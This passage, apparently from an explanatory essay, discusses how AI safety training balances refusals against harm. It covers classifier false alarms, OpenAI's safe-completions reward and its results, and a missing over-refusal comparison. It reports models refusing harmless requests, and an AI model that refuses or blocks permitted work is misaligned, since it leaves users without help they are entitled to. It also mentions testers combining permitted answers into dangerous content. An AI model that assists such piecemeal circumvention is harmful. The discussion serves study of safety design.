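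The same level of caution can block more harmless work when a model is more capable. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cybersecurity, and expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work. These classifiers give fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Training can also shift the balance between refusing malicious requests and helping with harmless ones. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

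### Answering in part

The discussion so far has assumed that a system either answers or refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the safe part of an answer. The older training method taught a model to guess the user's intent and then comply or refuse. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details when asked about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the figures when given the first request, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

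In training, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. Suppose a full answer has h = 1 and s = 0.4, a partial answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0.2 and s = 1. The rewards are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so the partial answer gets the highest reward.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but their reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so extra helpfulness can make up for lower safety. If the full answer had s = 0.7, it would beat the fully safe partial answer. The reward is also averaged over draws, so a model that gives a perfect answer 99% of the time and a severe violation 1% of the time scores 0.99, more than one that always gives a safe answer with h = 0.9. And because s cannot go below zero, a catastrophe lowers the reward no more than any other severe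 violation.

The measured results are nonetheless good. OpenAI compared two otherwise identical models, one trained to refuse and one trained on safe completions, and had people rate their replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. It did the same for o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways.

| | Trained to refuse | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
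| Rated more helpful than the other | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Remaining failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a model judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A chance constraint on unsafe replies doesn't account for this improvement, while limits on mean harm and the CVaR of harm do. In the controlled comparison, however, unsafe replies to openly malicious requests about illicit acts were slightly more common with the new training, though Yuan and colleagues think these were probably minor.

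Partial answers may also be harder to exploit by rewording, since the limit applies to what the reply contains and not to how innocent the question sounds. But a user can sometimes combine permitted answers into something dangerous, as the testers did with Fable 5.1. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It refuses the same requests as before but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, which recovers less help than partial answers do.

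### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tuned one model to each of the four criteria and counted the harmless requests it refused. Chittepu and colleagues came closest by training the same model under a mean limit and under a CVaR weighting, but they measured lost help with a reward model instead of an over-refusal test. Einbinder and colleagues counted needless interventions, but they compared decoding methods, not criteria. Al Hasan and Biswas counted both kinds of error, but across models that also differ in many other ways.

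A fair comparison would also match how strict the limits are, because a loose CVaR limit can easily lead to fewer refusals than a strict limit on the mean. One way is to let each design refuse the same share of harmless requests, say 2%, and then measure the mean, frequency, tail and worst observed case of the remaining harm. Estimating the refusal rate would take several sampled outputs per prompt, and estimating the harm would take far more.
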